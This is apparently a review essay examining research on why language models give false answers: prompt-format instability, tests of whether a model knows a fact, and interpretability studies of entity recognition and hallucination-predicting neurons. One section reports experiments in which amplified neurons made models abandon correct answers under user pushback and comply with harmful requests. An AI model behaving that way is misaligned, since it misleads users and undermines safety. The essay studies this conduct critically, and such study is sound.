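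Hu and colleagues reply that the shortcut is not a preference for famous names but an association between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or an institution. Einstein's general fame would then matter less than how often he appears with special relativity. This is a reasonable refinement, but they don't count how often the names and attributes occur together in any training text, so it remains untested. It also fits poorly with their mathematics, in which the advantage of the wrong candidate is

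π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k*, t*), where π(k, t) = π(k) × π(t | k).

Here k is a candidate and t is its associated task. The subscript s marks the wrong candidate and the asterisk marks the right one. The factor π(k) is how often the candidate appears in training, so greater fame should increase the number of errors unless the other factor, π(t | k), offsets it.

A simpler explanation is missing knowledge. Models know more about famous people, so when the wrong candidate is famous, they are more likely to know the fact that rules that person out. The results of the yes/no questions are evidence that this fact matters. When a model got exactly one of the two right, it erred more often if it had missed the fact that rules out the wrong candidate than if it had missed the fact about the right one. This held in all eight configurations, with rates of 46% and 32% for GPT-5.2 on high thinking. Comparing famous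 and less famous candidates only where the model knows both facts would show whether fame has any further effect.

If a model has often seen the two candidates discussed together, Hu and colleagues expect it to have learned to tell them apart and to avoid the error. With this exception, almost any pattern of errors could fit the theory unless someone measures how often each pair occurs together in training.

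A second theorem gives a lower bound on the size of the error:

loss ≥ ½(γ + γ*).

The loss is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and those of an ideal model. γ is how much more probability the model gives the wrong answer than the right one, and γ* is how much more the ideal model gives the right one. If the model gives Einstein 0.7 and Fermi 0.3, while the ideal model gives Fermi 1, the loss is at least ½(γ + γ*) = ½(0.4 + 1) = 0.7. The bound applies only once the model prefers the wrong answer, so it measures the mistake but doesn't explain why the model makes it.

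### Everyday problems with a tempting answer

The other part of TrapQA contains 500 everyday problems in which missing facts are an unlikely cause of error. In one, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Hu and colleagues report that many models recommend walking, even though the person needs to bring the car. They argue that short distances and walking appear together so often in training text that "50 metres" influences the answer more than "car wash" does.

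They took a database of the first words people think of in response to other words, and used GPT to turn some of these associations into problems with two options. In each problem, the tempting option fits the association but can't achieve the goal. DeepSeek without reasoning chose wrongly in 36.4% of cases, Claude in 16.2%, GPT-5.2 in 8.8% and Gemini in 3.6%. The models ranked in the same order on the scientist questions with little or no thinking, which suggests that the two tests partly measure the same ability, though four models is a small sample.

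These errors are good evidence that models can fail for reasons other than lacking an obscure fact. They are weaker evidence that a particular association caused the failure, because the database records people's associations, not their frequency in training text. A direct test would vary the suspected cue, such as distance. If a model recommends walking at 50 metres but driving at five kilometres, the distance is influencing its answer, and the correct answer at five kilometres doesn't show that it accounted for the car. If it recommends walking at any distance, it is probably failing to account for the car for some other reason.

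### Whether an answer stays wrong in other formats

When a model gives a false answer to a question it can answer, the error depends on how the prompt is written. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt format to see which errors persisted. They use "prompt multiplicity" to describe cases where different formats lead a model to different answers to the same question, even if its overall accuracy hardly changes.

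They measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of questions for which at least two formats produce different answers. Self-consistency applies to a single question and is the probability that two randomly chosen formats produce the same answer:

SC = 1 − P(answer in format i ≠ answer in format j).

Ganesh and colleagues call an answer prompt-agnostic if its self-consistency, the probability that two random draws agree, is at least 0.8. Otherwise they attribute the answer to randomness, even if it is correct in the standard format. If a model chooses the same answer in nine of ten formats, its self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If it chooses the same answer in eight formats and the same alternative in the other two, its self-consistency is 0.68.

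Stable accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, with standard deviations below half a percentage point. But at least one change of format altered the answer to 61% of the questions for Llama 2 and 31% for Llama 3. This measure, called ambiguity, can exaggerate the instability because a single deviating format is enough for a question to count.

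In one example from Med-HALT, a pregnant woman may have Lyme disease, and the right treatment is amoxicillin. Llama 3 8B's answer changed with the order of the options. Its instruction-tuned version chose tetracycline every time, despite the drug's known risks in pregnancy. A benchmark that used only one order could count both as the same kind of error.

Most errors on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, persisted across prompt variations, while errors on Med-HALT were much more often random. This fits the idea that models learn popular myths from their training text but often guess at medical questions. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the worked examples before the question for TruthfulQA but shuffled the answer options for Med-HALT. Shuffling the options could easily change answers more often, whatever the model knows.

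An error that persists in every format can't count as a known-fact error on this evidence, since no format produced the right answer. If the model is also certain, the error belongs with what Simhi and colleagues call uninformed guesses, though a myth that the model learned from many documents isn't really a guess. Known-fact errors would mostly fall under randomness, together with ordinary guesses. We therefore can't tell from consistency whether the model lacks a fact, and Ganesh and colleagues deliberately avoid claims about what models know.

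They also compared four measures that researchers use to detect hallucinations. The measures tended to distinguish consistent from inconsistent answers more reliably than correct from incorrect ones. On TruthfulQA, none of the four differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers, but all four differed between consistent and inconsistent ones. On the other two datasets, several measures did differ between correct and incorrect answers.

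All these results apply only to multiple-choice questions. The option to which the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length, is counted as its answer. The model therefore can't abstain or give a false answer that isn't on the list, and with so few options, guesses will often agree by chance. Ganesh and colleagues used only this format because another model would have to judge free-form answers, which could add its own inconsistencies.

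### What it takes to show that a model knows a fact

A single right answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. Ganesh and colleagues found that models were about 25–30% accurate on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, but consistently right on only 15–20% of the questions. On these figures, a third or more of the right answers may have depended on the format.

Six right answers to the same prompt are better evidence that a model has learned a fact, but it could still be making the same guess each time. For example, a model might have learned that polar bears and Arctic foxes both live in Greenland, but not which one is the national animal. It might still answer "polar bear" six times because polar bears are more famous. If a new prompt then leads it to answer "Arctic fox", the error looks like a failure to use a fact it had learned, although it never learned which animal was right.

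A few lucky guesses could account for many of the known-fact errors that Simhi and colleagues counted, because the error rates are low. If one in ten supposedly known facts were a lucky guess, and half of these guesses changed in a new prompt, the error rate would be 5%, which is about the rate on TriviaQA. Nobody has measured how many of the facts are lucky guesses, so this calculation only shows how sensitive the result is to them.

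A stronger test would ask about similar subjects with different answers. Canada also has polar bears, but its national animal is the beaver. A model that names the right animal for both places is less likely to be guessing from the local wildlife. Questions with many possible answers also help, since a guess between two oceans is often right. Calderon and colleagues ask for the subject instead of the object, which checks whether the model can use the fact in both directions. A model that fails this check may still know the fact, because models often learn a fact in only one direction.

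Tests that rely on written answers can also miss knowledge. Simhi and colleagues cite evidence that a model can encode a fact and still consistently fail to write it. They suggest that future work could classify facts by the model's internal representations instead.

If a model must answer correctly in every wording to count as knowing a fact, known-fact errors can't exist, because any error would show that the model didn't know the fact. If one right answer is enough, many known-fact errors may involve facts that the model once guessed correctly. Researchers could require right answers to one, three or ten different wordings, then measure the error rate on new wordings. If the rate falls towards zero as the requirement rises, most known-fact errors involve facts the model knew only weakly. If it levels off well above zero, models also make errors about facts they know firmly.

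## What happens inside the model when it answers falsely

A model's answers can show that it has a fact, but they seldom show why the model failed to use it. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can investigate the cause by changing the intermediate vectors it computes while processing a prompt and observing how the answer changes.

### From the name to the answer

Cheang and colleagues say a model recalls a fact in three steps, an account they take from earlier work by Mor Geva and others. To continue "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the model chooses the next token using the vector at the last position, the word "of". In the early layers, the model adds information about Obama to the vectors for his name. In the middle layers, attention carries some of this information to the last position. The upper layers then extract the attribute needed to complete the sentence,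 which gives "Honolulu" a high score.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found a similar pathway in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They ran a model on a prompt about something it knew, saved its vectors, and inserted them one at a time into a run on a prompt about something it didn't know. If an inserted vector restored the preference for the right answer, that position and layer carried the fact. Early attention heads gathered the parts of a name into its last token, and later heads moved the relevant attribute from there to the end of the prompt.

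Both explanations of false answers fit this pathway. If the model never learned where someone was born, the early layers have no birthplace to add. If it has linked Obama to both Honolulu and Chicago, the early layers may supply both cities, and the later layers may extract the wrong one.

### Blocking the name

To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues gave two base models 12,293 unfinished sentences about people, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The others asked for a mother, a spouse or a date of birth. The researchers then blocked attention to the person's name and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

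JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), with M = ½(P + Q),

where P and Q are the probabilities before and after the change. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0, when nothing changes, to 1, when the two distributions have no answer in common.

Suppose there are fifty possible cities, and a model gives each a probability of 0.02 when it can't use the name. If it gives "Chicago" 0.9 when it can use the name, and splits the rest equally among the other cities, the divergence is about 0.69. If it instead gives "Portland" 0.06 and splits the rest equally, the divergence is about 0.008.

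Cheang and colleagues call an error associated if its divergence is higher than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated, as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 | 14% |

The proportions depend heavily on how well known the person is. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by the monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. For the least popular group, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular group, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors made up about 1% of the errors about the least popular people and 29% of those about the most popular. This roughly fits the idea that ignorance causes most errors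 about rare facts, while competing associations cause more of the errors about common ones. Even for the most popular people, however, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones.

The models' vectors also differed between the two kinds of error. In LLaMA, the vectors for the person's name were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors. At layer 25 of 32, the vectors at the last position had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 across unassociated errors, compared with 0.2 across correct answers and across associated errors. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) For unassociated errors, little information about the person had reached the last position, so the vector there mostly reflected the wording that the prompts shared. The model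 then spread its probability over many possible names.

### Which errors leave a trace

Cheang and colleagues tested five detectors on each kind of error. The table shows the AUROC scores for LLaMA. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Vector for the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
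| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A separate test that compared five answers to the same prompt gave a similar result, with scores of 0.62 and 0.84.

They also fine-tuned LLaMA to decline to answer some questions. One version was trained to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, slightly below the 29.5% it declined of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained the model on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors.

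Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. The training results support this well. A model can learn to abstain when it has little information about a person, but learning to abstain is much harder when it has recalled the wrong information.

### What the split leaves undecided

The 16% figure depends on where Cheang and colleagues set the threshold, so it doesn't measure how many errors come from associations. If the divergences for correct answers are spread evenly around their average, half of the correct answers also fall below the threshold. An error that depends on the name as much as those correct answers do still counts as unassociated. A lower threshold that nine tenths of correct answers exceed would move some errors, perhaps many, into the associated group. Cheang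 and colleagues report the split for only one threshold.

The way the errors were sorted also explains part of the gap in the detection scores. In the example with fifty cities, blocking the name had a large effect only because the model had been confident of "Chicago". Sorting errors by the size of this effect is therefore nearly the same as sorting them by confidence, so a detector based on probability is bound to do better on unassociated errors. The detectors that use whole vectors are more informative because they could have used any sign of falsehood besides confidence. The best of them scored 0.69 on associated errors, so the vectors contain some such sign, but a weak one.

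As a further check, Cheang and colleagues corrupted the vectors for the name instead of blocking attention to it. This again affected correct answers and associated errors strongly and unassociated errors less. Because information about the name reaches the last position through attention, corrupting the name should matter mainly where blocking attention to it does, so this result may not be the independent confirmation they consider it to be.

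A false answer's dependence on the name does not show that the name is a trigger, since correct answers depend on it too. Some associated errors may also be guesses based on how a name looks, like those Saynova and colleagues found with generated names. Blocking the name would remove the basis for such a guess.

Words outside the name can also be a trigger. In the Elton John example, the false answer came partly from the words "successful singer", which would remain in the prompt if a researcher blocked a name elsewhere in it. An error caused by such a phrase could count as unassociated. The share of associated errors could therefore be higher or lower than the share of errors that triggers cause.

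Blocking the name also can't show whether associated errors override facts that the model has, because a question without the name has no true answer. The tests for known-fact errors could show this.

### Familiar names and missing facts

Cheang and colleagues studied models that were completing sentences, a task that leaves little room for abstaining. Chat models go through post-training, which often teaches them to decline questions they can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for the part of the model that controls whether it declines, and found that declining depends partly on whether the model recognises the name in the question.

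They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. To compare the model's vectors for the two groups, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a vector x down into a small number of directions from a large dictionary:

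x ≈ Σ aⱼdⱼ + b.

Here dⱼ is a direction, aⱼ is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant vector. For any x, most aⱼ are zero. For each direction, Ferrando and colleagues calculated the share of known entities for which it was active and subtracted the same share for unknown entities. They then looked for directions that separated known from unknown entities for all four kinds of entity.

One direction was active mainly for known entities and another mainly for unknown ones. The unknown direction responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". The directions that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In another test, with 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown direction was active more often and the known direction less often.

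Ferrando and colleagues then changed these directions in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities:

- Adding the unknown direction made the model decline almost every question. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.
- Removing the unknown direction from the model's weights, so that no layer could write to it, greatly reduced how often the model declined.
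- Adding the known direction made the model decline slightly less often. In one example, it invented an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without the change.

The removal experiment is the strongest evidence that the model uses this direction when it declines. In the other two, the researchers added vectors about twice as long as the model's own, which could disturb the model in ways unrelated to familiarity. Adding the unknown direction had a large effect on the model's behaviour and adding the known one had only a small effect, so the evidence is stronger that unfamiliar names make the model decline than that familiar names make it answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

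The unknown direction also affects recall. When it is active, the later attention heads that normally extract an entity's attributes attend less to the entity. This may help explain why so little information about the person reaches the last position in unassociated errors, although Cheang and colleagues studied different models.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model from Anthropic, seems to decline to answer by default. Features (directions in the model's internal activity) that mark the assistant's turn activate others that represent being unable to answer. The model also treats names as unknown by default, but when it recognises a name, features for that person suppress the tendency to decline. Changing these features can make the model answer as if it knew something it doesn't, or decline when it does know. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name and gave a wrong title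 when asked for a paper by that person. Recognising the name had apparently suppressed the tendency to decline, although the model couldn't name a correct paper.

This mechanism combines the two explanations. The model doesn't give a correct title because it lacks the knowledge, and the familiar name in the input leads it to answer instead of abstaining. An association between the researcher and a subject may determine which false title it gives. Wang and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect with their invented people. Models abstained less often when asked about strangers whose surnames predicted an attribute.

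A familiar name, however, isn't a trigger in Sun and colleagues' sense, because it makes the model more likely to answer at all rather than to give one particular false answer. The same name might lead to a wrong paper title in one prompt and a wrong birthday in another, so a search for a repeated false output could miss it.

If familiarity causes false answers in this way, they should be most common when a model recognises a person's name but has learned few facts about them. The model should abstain about complete strangers and answer correctly about the most famous people. Another test is to misspell a half-familiar name, as in "Michael Joordan", so that a reader still understands the question but the model no longer recognises the name. If the model then abstains instead of answering falsely, recognition had made it answer. The misspelling could also stop the model from retrieving facts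 it has learned, so the test should use questions that it can't answer correctly with the right spelling either.

The mechanism explains only some false answers. It doesn't explain errors about facts the model knows, because the model is right to treat those subjects as familiar. It also depends on the model tending to decline questions, and that tendency may be weak if grading has taught it to guess.

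### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the source of false answers in smaller units. A neuron in a feed-forward network produces a single number, which the network multiplies by a fixed vector and adds to its output. Gao and colleagues measured a neuron's contribution at each token as

‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖,

the length of the vector that neuron j adds, divided by the length of the network's whole output.

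Researchers had a language model answer TriviaQA questions ten times each, then kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered falsely. They trained a classifier to use the neurons' contributions to tell the two groups apart, with a penalty that made it ignore all but the most useful neurons, and it ended up using fewer than one in a thousand. With Llama-3.3-70B, it correctly classified 82.7% of new TriviaQA answers, compared with 68.4% for a classifier that used the same number of random neurons. It also worked on biomedical questions and mostly worked on questions about things that don't exist, although for Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than chance on the latter.

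A model can answer a question wrongly ten times out of ten without giving the same answer each time. For example, a model that picks a random date for an unknown birthday will be wrong nearly every time. The training examples therefore mix errors the model repeats consistently with guesses, and the neurons may partly detect that the model lacks a fact.

Gao and colleagues tested the neurons' role by multiplying their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading statements in the prompt, give up correct answers when a user objected, and carry out harmful requests. In Gemma-3-4B, however, the tendency to give in to objections first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth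 or safety.

This intervention is good evidence that the neurons influence how readily a model goes along with a user, and perhaps whether it answers or abstains. None of the four tests measures how often the model gets ordinary factual questions wrong, so the tests don't show that the neurons cause the false answers they predict. The test with misleading statements counts a model as compliant when it follows its prompt. If the prompt makes a false claim about Marie Curie and the model repeats it, the model is following the prompt faithfully even though its answer is false.

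The same classifiers predicted errors in the corresponding base models, and post-training had changed these neurons relatively little. The signal therefore exists before post-training, which fits Kalai and colleagues' view that errors begin in pretraining. Gao and colleagues' evidence from base models shows only that the neurons predict errors, not that they have the same effect there as in the post-trained models.

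Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Neurons predicted hallucinations on all three question sets, though only weakly on one. For Gemma 3 4B, nine of 348,160 neurons gave an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA. On biomedical questions, eight neurons gave 0.97.

But it mattered little which neurons the classifier selected. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues examined in Gemma, 19 were highly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, a classifier of this kind keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily. Refitting it on resampled data produced selections that shared, on average, between 45% and 69% of the neurons in either selection. No neuron was selected for all three question sets. The signal is probably spread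 over many neurons, of which a classifier selects only a sample.

Cavus and colleagues also switched the selected neurons off. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, although it might be expected to rise if these neurons caused false answers. The drop is statistically significant, and they take it as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. However, switching off random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may come from disturbing the model, regardless of which neurons are switched off. They didn't test whether the change damaged the model's other abilities.

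Accuracy is also the wrong measure for testing the over-compliance explanation. If switching off the neurons makes the model less compliant, it should abstain more, but Cavus and colleagues score an explicit refusal as incorrect. Accuracy would therefore stay the same when "I don't know" replaced a false answer and fall when it replaced a correct one. Counting false answers and abstentions separately would show whether switching off the neurons prevents errors.

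### When the answer is in the prompt

Some studies of model internals put the relevant information in the prompt so that the model isn't missing the facts it needs. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) examines ambiguous words. In one example, the word "river" in the prompt shows that "bank" means a riverside, but a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, continues as if it meant a financial institution.

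Their method calculates which words the vector at the last position favours at each layer. For each favoured word v, it finds the part of the prompt that most supports v, replaces that token with an unrelated one, and measures the effect on another word w:

Ω(v ⇒ w) = P(w | original prompt) − P(w | altered prompt).

A large positive value means that the evidence for v also supports w. In the example, the favoured words are about rivers in earlier layers and about money in later layers. Bhatia and colleagues call this shift "drift" and attribute it to words that often occur together in training text.

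Replacing a token shows that it contributes to a particular answer in that prompt, but not that the association came from the training text or that the token would have the same effect in other prompts.

Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to score how faithfully explanations from their method and others described each error. Across four models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer, their method averaged 0.71 and Sun and colleagues' tracing averaged 0.56. But the scoring model received only the prompt, the model's answer, the correct answer and a written explanation. It could check whether the explanation named the relevant cue, but not whether it matched the computations of the model that made the error. The scores therefore measure how convincing the explanations are more than how accurate they are.

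Li and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b-chat 5,000 questions about films, each with up to 20 facts written as short strings such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". These always included the facts that connect the question to its answer, which they call the core. They measured how much more attention the model paid to the core than to the rest of the input, and also grounding, the similarity between the model's vectors for its answer and its vectors for the relevant facts. They then divided the answers at the median of each measure. The table shows the error rates for the resulting groups, along with those for a second set of questions that require combining two facts.

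| Attention to the core | Grounding | Errors, one fact needed | Errors, two facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% |

Li and colleagues interpret high attention to the core as reliance on a shortcut. This fits the results on questions that need two facts, where the model made far more errors when its attention to the core was high. It fits the results on simpler questions less well, where the error rate was highest when attention to the core was low. The word "shortcut" is also misleading, because the core contains the correct answer and is therefore the right place for the model to attend.

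Each quantity on its own is weakly related to errors. On the simpler questions, the correlation with answering correctly was −0.05 for attention and 0.15 for grounding, so neither accounts for much more than 2% of the variation. Weak grounding may also be a result of the error. If the model has written a name that isn't among the relevant facts, its vectors for that name will probably resemble those facts less, whatever caused the mistake.

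The two quantities together predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.83 for the Llama model, compared with 0.69 for the best of six other detectors. But the study identifies the core by tracing a path from the question to the known correct answer, so this detector can't be used in the same way on a question whose answer nobody has checked.

Li and colleagues changed nothing inside the model and describe their analysis as observational. The experiment therefore doesn't establish their suggestion that the model reverted to what it had memorised about the films. Replacing the films and people with invented ones would test this. If the errors became much rarer, memorised associations had probably been overriding the prompt. If the errors remained as common, the model was more likely having trouble reading the list.
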